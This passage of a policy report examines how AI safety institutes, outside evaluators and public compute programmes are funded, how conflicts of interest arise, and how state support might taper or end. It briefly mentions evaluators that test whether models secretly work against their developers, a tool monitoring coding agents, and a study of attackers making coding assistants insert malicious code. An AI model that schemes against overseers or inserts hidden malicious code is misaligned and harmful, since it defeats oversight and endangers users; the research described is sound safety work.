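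The fees also shaped the FDA's work. For the first ten years, the agency couldn't spend them on monitoring drugs already on sale. It had gained money for the part of its job that companies wanted done quickly, while safety monitoring had to compete for ordinary appropriations. Congress loosened the restriction in 2002 and removed the time limit on fee-funded monitoring in 2007.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious type of warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. These estimates rested on few cases, and the plausible range for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to almost 28 times.

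FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant link. Carpenter and colleagues corrected the data and stood by their main conclusion. In a larger 2012 study, Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems with drugs approved just before a deadline, and suggested that the rush cut short the final discussions. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review, which could explain part of the pattern.

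Faster reviews also saved lives. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had taken about 56,000 at the very most. The finding about deadlines doesn't have to rule out fees, since a government could keep the fees and relax the deadlines.

An AI safety institute already works to a kind of deadline, because the company chooses when to hand over a model and when to launch it. An institute that gets a model ten days before launch has only those ten days to influence the release. Industry fees could help it hire more testers, but if it promised in return to finish every test within two weeks, it might face the same problem as the FDA.

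A drug company can't sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it, so the company also suffers if a lapse in fees leaves the agency without reviewers. But an AI developer could let a fee law expire and lose very little, because it can release a model in Britain without any verdict from the institute. That would give it more bargaining power than drug companies have ever had.

### Dependence on the ministry

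An institute that escapes the companies' influence may still have to please its ministers. The technology secretary, rather than the institute, signed the agreement with Google DeepMind. It covers access for testing, a possible "Gemini for Government" service for departments, a version of Google's model for English schools and support for automated laboratories. The two sides promised to avoid conflicts of interest over future purchases, but they didn't address the possibility that a minister hoping for Google's investment or software might prefer not to publicise a fault in its model.

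Ministers can also influence what the public hears. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the institute published its November 2026 letter on the growing risks of AI at the prime minister's request. The letter supported an argument he was making that day. The institute's directors might have found it harder to publish a letter saying that the government's own plans were unsafe. The Cabinet Office's announcement that Leung was stepping back said she had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September. Holding both roles probably helped her get the institute's findings heard at the top of government, but it also made her responsible for both the independent evidence and the policy based on it.

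Outside interests can also influence a safety institute through its ministry. openDemocracy reported that the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, had hired a senior civil servant who was leading the government's AI programme, then lent them back to do their old job. A rule that applied only to the safety institute's own staff would not cover this arrangement.

Yet closeness to ministers can help the institute. Narayan reportedly lobbied Washington to restore access in October, which an independent body without a minister's backing might have struggled to do. Full separation would protect the institute's reports but could weaken it in a dispute with a foreign government.

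### Matching safeguards to channels

To deal with companies that refuse to cooperate, Parliament could require developers to submit their most capable models for testing before selling them in Britain, an option Narayan (2026) left open in a September letter to MPs. Such a law would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't selling in Britain, and it couldn't oblige the US government to release a model. A company forced to comply might also supply only the model, so the institute would still want enough goodwill that the company's engineers would explain strange results.

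Publication needs its own rule, because an institute could have full access and still be unable to report what it found. A good model is Google's Project Zero, a software security team that generally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An AI safety institute could give developers a similar period, then publish its conclusion without anything that would help an attacker. Only a security official outside the institute should be able to extend the delay, and the reason should go to a parliamentary committee. The institute should have the same right to publish when a minister objects.

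Cooling-off periods, which temporarily bar former staff from certain jobs, address the expectation of being rewarded with a job at a developer. A one-year ban on all work for AI developers would probably stop many good people from joining the institute, since they already give up a lot of money to work there. A narrower ban could cover senior managers and jobs that involve dealing with former colleagues. The institute could take other staff off work on a developer's models while they negotiate a job with that developer. Six months' paid leave for an employee on £145,000 would cost about £72,500, which seems cheap if it protects an important test.

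The simplest protection against dependence on donated resources is to pay essential costs with public money and use donated credits only for work that could stop. The biosecurity lab could also keep its data in a form that works with several companies' models, and try moving one project to another model each year. If the move proved impossible, the government would learn how dependent the lab had become while it still had time to act.

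A pooled levy would go further by making all large developers pay into one fund at a rate set by law. Suppose five companies each gave an institute £12m a year. If the gifts were voluntary, one offended company could withdraw a fifth of the £60m budget. Under a levy, it would still have to pay. But all five could lobby together for a lower rate, as drug companies negotiate together over fees, so the law shouldn't make the levy expire on the same day as the institute's mandate. Consumer groups and independent scientists should also take part in any talks about what the money buys.

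Multi-year budgets protect a safety institute from its ministry, provided that ministers can't threaten the next budget whenever they dislike a report. Setting the budget for five years and basing the next one on an outside review would make it harder for ministers to apply the kind of pressure the technology secretary put on the Alan Turing Institute in 2025.

These protections can work against each other. A levy makes an institute less dependent on the Treasury but more exposed to the industry's collective lobbying, while a larger Treasury grant does the reverse. The British institute already has public money, so it doesn't yet need a levy, and introducing one would create a new rate to bargain over. A right to publish and a legal right of access to models on sale in Britain would probably do more for its independence.

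## How should state support for outside evaluators be reduced?

An outside evaluator that loses its government grant has to find funding elsewhere, and the companies whose models it tests can easily afford to provide it.

### What evaluators live on in 2026

METR, an American nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do by themselves and whether their developers might lose control of them. Most of its funding comes from donations. METR lists foundations, wealthy individuals and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models.

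METR's rule on donations from employees seems to have become stricter. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated forum post, METR's founder, Barnes, was open to such donations if they came from people below senior level and made up less than half of METR's funding. Barnes also explained that refusing money is expensive because METR needs more researchers and has to compete with "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies to recruit them.

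Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, began with philanthropic funding, including a grant of about $2.2m recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. It raised money from venture investors, though philanthropists still pay for some of its research and governance work.

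The announcement didn't rule out any source of income. Apollo Research said it would continue to evaluate leading developers' models and would first offer its new safety products to companies at the frontier of building or using AI agents. It now offers Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents, so it could end up selling software to a company whose models it is evaluating. Apollo has taken sensible precautions. It keeps the product team separate from its researchers and has reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders, with a second such seat if the board grows to six. However, the other two directors can outvote the independent one.

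Philanthropy creates dependence too. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the nonprofit, which tracks AI progress, received $22.7m in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which was also an early funder of Apollo. If the foundation changed its priorities, several organisations could run short of money in the same year. A fairly small government grant may therefore be worth more to an evaluator than its size suggests.

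### The hope that a law will create customers

Many supporters of evaluators hope that the state will pay while the field is small, and that a law will then require developers to buy evaluations. Fathom, which campaigns for this, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers". The plan fits the reasons for state support that are temporary, such as the shortage of skilled evaluators.

The most detailed American attempt is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation", or verifier. This covers developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5bn in revenue and spent at least $10bn on AI development. The verifier would judge whether the developer was doing enough to prevent catastrophes,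 such as an incident that kills more than 50 people.

The bill gives verifiers strong access. A developer must promptly give its verifier unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models it uses only internally. The developer may impose security rules, but the verifier must describe any important limit on its access in its report. The verifier must report at least every six months and send each report to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer can't quietly ask for a softer version before officials see the first one. The developer must then publish a redacted copy.

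Under Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, CAISI would have certified the verifiers and received their audits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The July bill gives those jobs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. That official would write the rules on conflicts of interest, make verifiers disclose their funding, and license only organisations that have shown they are independent of the AI industry.

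But the industry would also be paying the verifiers. Each developer would choose its own, and the section on verifiers doesn't regulate their fees. A separate section would require a wider group of developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety plans. For those audits, the bill bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bans any payment that depends on the result. The Under Secretary could probably extend those rules to verifiers, but a developer could still replace its verifier after a bad report.

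Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but still wanted changes. The bill has made little progress in Congress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists its introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one co-sponsor was pushing for a committee session on it in September. By mid-September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut".

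Faisal (2026) reports in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* that the chair of the House energy committee said in September that the bill would go no further, and that its sponsors have since released a revised outline. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. A government that cut its grants to evaluators now because it expected a law would be cutting them before the law had created any customers for the evaluators.

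The bill would also make demand for evaluations depend heavily on federal law. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). If a later Congress repealed the federal requirement without restoring the states' powers, evaluators could lose much of their income at once.

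### Why the client's money is different

Suppose a verifier earns $40m a year, including $10m from one developer, and finds a serious weakness. A blunt report would raise the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $3m. A mild report would raise the chance of the verifier losing its licence, and with it all $40m, by 2 points, an expected loss of $0.8m. The mild report is therefore in the verifier's financial interest, though it might still write the blunt one because its staff care about safety or its reputation.

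The bill tries to raise the price of being mild. The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if models that the verifier approved turn out to lack adequate protection against catastrophe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a proper remedy that the developer ignored. That would be a powerful threat if failures were common. Catastrophes are rare, though, and a weak report may go unnoticed for years. The bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so courts would add little pressure. (There is a good reason for the immunity, since without it few small organisations could afford the risk of doing this work.)

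### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since the 1990s, it had required many polluting factories to hire a private firm to audit their emissions every year. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, whose report went to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

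Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random instead of letting the factory choose. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of taking real measurements. Independent engineers then repeated some of the readings at a random sample of the factories, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

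Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the reported readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully when the pool paid them, which is strong evidence that the incentives mattered, not just the honesty or skill of particular auditors. The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

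Because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, nobody can say how much each contributed. A government that copied only central payment might get much less than an 80 per cent improvement.

### What would carry over to AI

The conflict of interest would carry over to AI evaluation almost unchanged. Back-checks would too, and they may even be easier, because a second team can run the same test on an identical copy of a model, whereas a factory's smoke changes from day to day. The FRONTIER Act partly provides for back-checks, since the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. But Gujarat's auditors knew that someone would check a random share of their work. An official who has to decide each time whether to order a check may rarely do so, especially if the developer objects.

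Measurement is harder for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates and an accepted way to measure them, so a large gap between two readings suggested that somebody had cheated or been careless. But two honest evaluators can disagree about whether an AI model would help someone make a weapon, because one found a better way to prompt it. Paying evaluators to match the back-check could therefore encourage them to use the same standard tests as everyone else, since they would lose money if an unusual test found a danger that the back-check missed.

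The shortage of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. If a country has only two qualified organisations and one specialises in biology, random assignment leaves a developer facing much the same people each time. Those people may also hope to work for that developer one day, even if someone else pays them now. Rotation also takes time, since each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems. In November 2026, Apollo Research described a pilot in which six evaluators spent four months examining OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of its models. Replacing such a team every year would waste much of what it had learned, so assignments of about three years, with random back-checks by another team, would probably work better.

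The factories in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator could punish them. Better reports about AI models would still inform the public, but they would change developers' behaviour less in a country where the state has no power to act on the reports.

### Fees, a levy or a contract

When a start-up grant ends, developers can hire evaluators directly, developers can pay a levy into a fund for evaluators assigned by a public body, or the state can buy evaluations under a long contract. The choice depends largely on the number of evaluators and developers.

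Direct fees are the simplest option to run and let the market grow quickly, but each evaluator needs many clients to avoid depending too much on any one of them. Suppose six developers each hire one evaluator at the same price. If there are three evaluators with two clients each, every evaluator gets half its income from each client. If there is only one evaluator, it gets about 17 per cent from each client, but developers have no alternative and the government can't compare it with another evaluator. Adding evaluators therefore increases competition but also makes each one more dependent on its clients. To keep every client below a quarter of an evaluator's income, each evaluator needs at least five equal clients, so four evaluators would need 20 developers.

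The American sponsors' redrafted proposal gives verifiers fewer potential clients. The June draft would have required developers with more than $500m in annual revenue to hire a verifier, whereas the July bill covers only companies of a size few have reached. The change spares smaller firms an expense but leaves verifiers dependent on a handful of very large customers. The yearly compliance audits, which cover a wider group, would help a little. So would customers outside the industry, such as insurers or banks that want to know whether a model is safe to use.

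A levy works with far fewer clients, since an annoyed developer can't withdraw its share, but it needs legislation. It would also give a lot of power to the public body that assigns the work, which could punish a troublesome evaluator as effectively as a client could. Assigning the work by lottery among qualified evaluators limits that power, but requires several evaluators to draw from. Under the FRONTIER Act, the duty to hire a verifier begins a year after the government has licensed the first one with capacity to take on work, which would be too early for a lottery.

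A long state contract makes more sense where there are only one or two evaluators, or where the tests use classified knowledge. The United States has a well-developed model in its federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centres for a government sponsor, which gives the centres long-term work and access to sensitive information that ordinary contractors don't get. In return, federal purchasing rules bar the centres from using that position to compete with private firms, and the sponsor can restrict or forbid work for anyone else.

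An agreement with such a centre lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the centre, whether another source could do the work, and whether the centre has stayed objective, independent and technically up to date. The agreement must also provide for an orderly end. These rules require the sponsor to judge separately whether the work is needed and whether the centre is still fit to do it, which none of the American bills on CAISI requires. But the sponsor conducts the review itself, and an agency that has relied on a centre for decades will seldom find that it can manage without it. Even so, the number of centres has fallen from 74 in 1969 to a little over 40, although some that lost the status carried on under another name.

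A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes using four of these centres to test AI models. A recent executive order set up secret tests of models' hacking abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency both help set the standard and decide which models meet it. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would have the centres run the tests and report the results, while the director kept the final decision. The memo estimates the cost at $30m to $75m in the first year and $20m to $50m a year after that. It suggests a one-year pilot if the full sum isn't available.

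The Federation of American Scientists argues that the centres would have no stake in the outcome because developers don't fund them. But their sponsor, the Defense Department, could still influence them. It buys and uses AI, and might prefer not to hear that a model it relies on is dangerous. The centres' reports would be classified, so outsiders couldn't check them. The testing is also voluntary, so developers could decline to take part. And a contract of this kind isn't really a reduction in state support. It suits work that will never have private customers, which the government should expect to keep funding.

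### A taper that follows the market

The government could tie each reduction in the grant to the state of the market. A fixed schedule, such as cutting the grant by a third each year from 2028, would be easy to understand, but nobody knows how many evaluators or clients there will be then. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| State of the market | Who pays for required tests | What the state's grant still covers |
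|---|---|---|
| Fewer than four qualified evaluators | The state, by grant or long contract | All core costs |
| At least four evaluators, but some rely on one client for over 25% of their income | Developers, through a levy and assigned evaluators | Public-interest work, and core costs on a falling scale |
| At least four evaluators, none relying on one client for over 25% | Developers, directly or through the levy | Public-interest work |

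Four is a reasonable minimum because one evaluator may have a conflict of interest and another may be fully booked, leaving two to choose from. "Qualified" should mean that an evaluator has passed a blind trial with planted flaws. "Public-interest work" is work that no developer would order, such as publishing test methods. After graduation, the NSF's centres cut much of this kind of work first, so this part of the grant should not taper with the rest. Back-checks also need public money, from a separate budget, because an evaluator shouldn't pay for or choose the people who check it.

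Someone other than the evaluators and the ministry should do the counting. The FRONTIER Act would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on the number of licensed verifiers, their capacity and their independence from the industry. Congress could tie the grant reductions to that report at little extra cost. Each reduction should happen only after the market has met the condition for two consecutive years, and the grant should go back up if evaluators merge or a developer buys one.

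Under a conditional taper, an evaluator might keep relying on one dominant client to preserve its grant. Basing the taper on figures for the whole field reduces this incentive, since no evaluator's grant then depends only on its own accounts, but with four evaluators each still has considerable influence over the result. The conditions may also never be met, in which case the start-up grant would become permanent without anyone having decided that it should. The government therefore needs a review date, perhaps after five years. If the market still hadn't developed by then, the government should stop calling the money start-up support and choose between a levy and a long contract.

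The income figures also have to include gifts in kind. Suppose an evaluator has £6m in cash, of which £1m, or 17 per cent, comes from one developer. That share looks safe. But if the same developer also provides free model access that would cost £3m to buy, its share is £4m out of £9m, or 44 per cent. METR refuses company money, which is stricter than anything in the American bill, yet even METR would need to find a replacement if its free model access stopped.

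## When should a public compute programme end or change?

A government can cut an evaluator's grant in stages because most of the money pays salaries. Spending on a supercomputer is harder to phase out because most of the cost comes before researchers can use it. The chips also become outdated quickly, since newer ones do the same work for less money and electricity. Yet users come to depend on the machine as they tune their code to its chips, store their data beside it and plan doctorates assuming it will still be running.

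### What a cluster costs over five years

Suppose a government pays £30m for a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and expects it to last five years. Electricity costs £2m a year, staff £1.5m, and maintenance and space another £1.5m, so running the cluster for five years costs £25m and the total is £55m. These figures are illustrative.

| Time | Spending | Choice open to the government |
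|---|---|---|
| Before the first order | £30m purchase | Buy, rent or do neither |
| Years 1 to 3 | £5m a year to run | Keep running unless use is very low |
| End of year 3 | No extra spending | Decide whether to replace the machine |
| Middle of year 4 | £30m order for the next machine, on top of running costs | Very little once it has signed |
| End of year 5 | Removal and data transfer | Switch to the new machine, or close |

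If researchers keep the GPUs busy 80 per cent of the time, they use about 7 million GPU-hours a year (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Each GPU-hour costs about £1.57 over the machine's life, but once the government has paid for the machine, providing one costs only about 71p.

Suppose a cloud company charges £2 for an equivalent hour. Closing the cluster after two years would save £15m in running costs, but renting replacement computing would cost researchers £42m, or £21m if the cloud price halved. At £2 an hour, early closure saves money only if use falls below about 29 per cent of capacity, or if the government can sell the chips for a good price.

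When the machine is due for replacement, the government can avoid the £30m as well, so it should compare £2 with £1.57. A modest fall in cloud prices could then make renting cheaper. The natural time to decide is therefore before each hardware refresh. If ordering and installing a machine takes 18 months, a review has to finish by about the end of year three. If the review came in year five, either the government would already have ordered the next machine, or researchers would have nothing to use while they waited for it.

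The five-year life is uncertain. A good deal of safety research uses small models, which old chips can still run, so a cluster too slow to train large systems may have several useful years left.

### America's pilot

NAIRR, the American programme, began in January 2024 with borrowed and donated capacity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the first contributions equalled about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Most of the contributions weren't available all year, and many of the machines were already nearly fully booked for other scientific work. According to NSF, Voltage Park, a cloud company, later promised a million H100 hours, enough to run about 114 chips for a year.

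By early 2025 researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours from the NAIRR Pilot, according to *One Year In* by OpenMined, a nonprofit that contributes to the pilot. Five thousand H100s running without a break would supply about 44 million hours a year. This comparison probably exaggerates the shortage, because the two figures may count different kinds of chip and people ask for more computing time when it is free. The pilot's 2025 slides listed more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects, but only 80 per cent of the partners' resources were in use, perhaps because some donors offered what they had to spare rather than what applicants needed.

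Research-intensive universities made 69 per cent of the requests and nonprofits 5 per cent. Applicants must be based in the United States. The programme has since added a quick route for small start-up projects and a separate one for long collaborations with its partners, as OpenMined's *Two Years In* describes.

The NSF planned to evaluate the pilot but assumed that NAIRR would continue. NSF's *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025) proposed to examine either the pilot's lessons for a full-scale NAIRR or its early results. The evaluation would cover only one topic area, chosen from three candidates that included safe and trustworthy AI. The plan mentioned interviews, documents and descriptive statistics, but no comparison with applicants who were refused.

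The evaluation also came too late to have much influence on whether the programme continued. It fell in fiscal 2026, which began on 1 October 2025. A month before that date, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) had invited bids to run the permanent operations centre. The NSF may have been right that the need was obvious, but if so, the pilot's expiry date in January 2026 was never a real opportunity to end the programme.

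By September 2026 the resource had supported over 800 projects and had more than 25 private partners, according to NSF. Some of the work is clearly about safety. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. It also lists a model for identifying crop pests and another for planning cancer treatment. These are worthwhile uses, but the project count doesn't show whether safety researchers got the computing time they needed.

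The new operations centre doesn't solve the supply problem. Its award doesn't cover buying infrastructure, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. In August 2026 NSF announced a separate $100m programme of state and regional hubs, which should add some capacity. For comparison, the NAIRR Task Force (2023), which designed the full resource for the government, estimated that it would cost $2.6bn over six years.

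NAIRR therefore still depends on partners who can leave, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Some researchers may be studying AI risks with resources from the companies that create those risks. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 to put NAIRR into law, Roll Call reported, but the law wouldn't require any company to keep contributing. Because donors' machines age on different schedules, NAIRR has no single hardware refresh date to prompt a review. The best substitute is the end of the operations award, around September 2031.

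### Britain's cancelled machine

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3bn of computing projects announced by its Conservative predecessor. About £800m was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh able to do a billion billion calculations a second, and £500m for the AI Research Resource. Ministers said the previous government had never budgeted for them. The university had already spent £31m on a building for the machine.

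Ministers stopped the Edinburgh project when it was cheapest to do so, before anyone had bought the hardware, but their reason was unrelated to whether researchers needed it. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, and in June it revived the Edinburgh project with up to £750m, ten months after stopping it.

A delay harms a computing project less than a research team, because the buyer gets newer chips. If the price of computing falls by a quarter each year, the same money buys a third more after a year's wait. The researchers still lose that year, and Edinburgh had an expensive building standing empty. But the government could reasonably have postponed the order while it studied demand, and then published its findings.

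The target of a twentyfold increase in computing capacity has some of the weakness of the American synthetic fuel programme's target for barrels of oil. A government can meet a capacity target whether or not anyone has good work to run on the machines, and if cloud prices fell sharply, it would still have to buy machines to keep its promise. *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), a government call for scientific projects, gives the cost of the expansion as £1bn.

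Britain's rules for allocating time on its existing machines make support easier to end. In one call, UKRI, the national research funding agency, offered 2 million GPU-hours for six-month projects. Each project could request 50,000 to 150,000 hours, so the call could support between 13 and 40 projects. Because the projects are so short, the government can close or redirect a machine without breaking many promises. The call also favoured teams whose salaries were already covered, because it offered computing time but no cash.

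The whole call amounted to about 4 per cent of the computing time Isambard-AI could supply in a year, based on the 5,444 GPUs reported in *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). UKRI particularly wanted projects that would help with economic growth, health care, crime, opportunity or clean energy, and didn't list AI safety. The AI Security Institute has priority time, but this doesn't reserve any hours for outside safety researchers.

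The official evaluation of the British machines can't say how many of the users' projects would have gone ahead anyway.

### California's plan without a planner

California passed a law in September 2025 for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A 14-member consortium is supposed to design it, report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and then dissolve. Planning first is sensible because a plan costs little and the state could drop the project before buying anything.

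The funding condition applies to the plan for CalCompute as well as to the computing cluster itself. According to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the whole section takes effect "only upon an appropriation". The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says the state can't form the consortium until the money is appropriated.

The main budget included no money for CalCompute. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report 2026-2027 Budget* (2026) lists none under the agency responsible for it, and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Changes in University of California General Fund Spending* (2026) lists none either. Legislators could have added money in August, but a consortium formed then would have had about four months to do its work. The state's register, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no report that month.

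The campaigners decided to write the report themselves. A nonprofit using the name CalCompute asked donors for $3,700 for AI tools and $10,000 for computing to produce it by the legal deadline. The report may be useful, but people who support a computing cluster are unlikely to conclude that California doesn't need one.

Even a properly funded consortium would have limited choices. The law requires "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", so the consortium couldn't recommend renting instead. It must list existing computing facilities and estimate the cost of a new one, but it doesn't have to measure unmet demand. The law also sets no date for reviewing the cluster once it is running. There are no users or allocations yet, so there are no results to evaluate.

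California's community colleges have asked the state for $21m to develop a more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). Their proposal says the network would cost a fraction of what commercial services charge. The University of California is considering a similar project while also signing another deal for ChatGPT. These projects would mostly serve students and staff, so they wouldn't replace a research cluster, but a planner would need to know how much spare capacity they might have.

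### Buying, renting and vouchers

In the illustrative budget, owning is cheaper than renting at £2 an hour only if researchers keep the cluster busy more than about 63 per cent of the time. A general research programme with a long queue can manage that, but one only for safety researchers might not. If safety researchers needed 100 GPUs all year, they would use a tenth of the cluster, and the government would do better to rent GPUs for them or reserve them a share of a larger machine.

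A government that rents computing power can stop when the contract ends. Cloud companies usually charge less for long reservations, but a three-year reservation commits the government much as a purchase would, and leaves it with no chips to sell at the end. Vouchers, which researchers spend with a cloud company of their choice, are the easiest form of support to taper. A ministry can cut a voucher budget from £10m to £6m the next year, but it can't easily scale down a supercomputer it has already bought.

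The drawback of this flexibility is dependence on the cloud companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models and have large stakes in other developers. Their terms of service might forbid a researcher from trying to break a model's safeguards, or the researcher might hesitate to show the cloud division of a rival developer how the attack works. A company could also raise its prices once several hundred projects had built their software around its tools. Vouchers that work with at least three suppliers, and a rule that projects keep their data in a portable form, would reduce both problems.

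Owning a cluster lets the state control who uses it and for what, which matters most for secret or embarrassing tests. The state still depends on the very few companies that make the chips. A ministry may also become attached to a cluster it owns, and the managers, the host university and the local MP will all have reasons to ask for a successor.

Britain now both owns and rents compute. The government's guidance, *AI Research Resource* (2026), added a call for cloud access in July. Granted AI, which sells help with grant applications, reports £250m for cloud capacity and £36m to upgrade Dawn, the Cambridge machine. Combining the two makes sense if owned machines meet steady demand and rented ones cover the peaks. If demand varied between 600 and 1,400 GPUs, for example, the government could own 600 and rent up to 800 more as needed. It could then stop renting quickly, and decide what to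 do with the owned machine when its hardware is next due for replacement.

### What to find out before buying again

A reviewer should first measure unmet demand, with a separate figure for safety research. The number of proposals that passed the quality threshold but got too little time to do the work, or none, is a better measure than total hours requested, because applicants pay nothing for the hours. If every good safety proposal gets its hours but the general queue is long, the government may still want a bigger machine, though it can't justify the expense on safety grounds. If safety proposals are losing to crop science and drug discovery, reserving a share of the present machine for them would help sooner than buying a new one.

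The reviewer should then get market prices for the same work, including storage and technical support. In the example, a cloud price below 71p would justify switching the cluster off at once. A price between 71p and £1.57 would justify running it to the end of its life without replacing it. Above £1.57, the government should probably replace the cluster, provided it expects use to stay high. Cloud prices can rise, so the reviewer shouldn't rely on a single low quotation.

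It is hard to tell how much of the research funded by SEMATECH-style subsidies would have happened anyway, but public computing offers an unusually good way to find out. UKRI's Innovator route sorts applications into three tiers, according to Startup Mag. The top tier gets priority, and some applicants in the middle tier may get computing time through a partial lottery. Because the lottery picks winners at random, a reviewer can compare them with the losers to estimate what difference the computing time made.

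Suppose 60 similar projects enter the lottery and 30 win. Two years later, 24 of the winners have finished their research, as have 15 of the losers, which found computing elsewhere. The comparison suggests that the machine made the difference for about nine projects, whereas someone who surveyed only the winners would credit it with all 24. With so few projects, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about two to 16 extra projects, so UKRI would need to combine several rounds. It would also have to follow up the losers, which funders rarely do. The result would apply only to middling proposals, since the strongest teams may have other ways of getting computing time.

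Finally, users need notice based on how long they have been told they can stay. If no allocation lasts more than six months, the operator can stop accepting projects six months before it switches off the machine, then keep the stored data available for another few months while people copy it. A doctoral student who needs the same machine for three years is at greater risk of disruption. The operator could offer such students vouchers to finish elsewhere, but moving code between different makers' chips takes time as well as money, so it should tell them the decision when the government makes it, at the end of year three.

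## What should a workable exit clause contain?

The law behind an AI safety institute must set a point at which the government decides whether to continue, change or end its support, because an institute has no equivalent of the ageing chips that force a supercomputer's owner to make a decision. The law must also specify what the government should find out before deciding, who should find it out, and what happens to the institute's work if funding ends.

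The fullest published proposal for an AI safety institute covers some of this. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, written by a policy fellow and published by the Federation of American Scientists, suggests expanding CAISI to an annual budget of $67m to $155m and authorising it for five years, with milestones and metrics. After three years, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would assess CAISI's effectiveness, and the National Academies would study its technical rigour. The core functions would later become permanent, while Congress would periodically reauthorise particular initiatives.

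This is a good outline, and the redraft below borrows much of it. But the memo lists testing, emergency advice and safety research as core functions, and these cover nearly everything the centre would do. It also doesn't specify the milestones or what would happen after a bad assessment.

### How sure should a government be before closing?

The more harm a wrong closure would do, the more evidence a government should want before closing an institute. Suppose closing an institute always saves £60m, but does £600m of harm if the country still needs it. (These figures and those in the examples below are illustrative.) If *q* is the chance that the country still needs the institute, the expected harm from closing it is £600m × *q*. Closure is worthwhile only if that is less than £60m, so *q* must be below 10 per cent.

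The earlier formula gives the same answer. A wrong closure does £600m of harm but saves £60m, so *C* is £540m, *K* is £60m, and *C*/(*K* + *C*) is 90 per cent.

A minister who sees a 20 per cent chance that the country still needs the institute should therefore keep it open or pay for a review. Suppose the reviewers are right nine times in ten, and the minister closes the institute only if they find that the country no longer needs it. The minister would close it in 74 cases out of 100, and two of those closures would be mistakes. On average this saves £44.4m and does £12m of harm, so the review is worth £32.4m. If the reviewers are right only seven times in ten, six closures in every 100 cases are mistakes, and the review is worth just £1.2m, which might be less than it costs.

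### Which functions should it cover?

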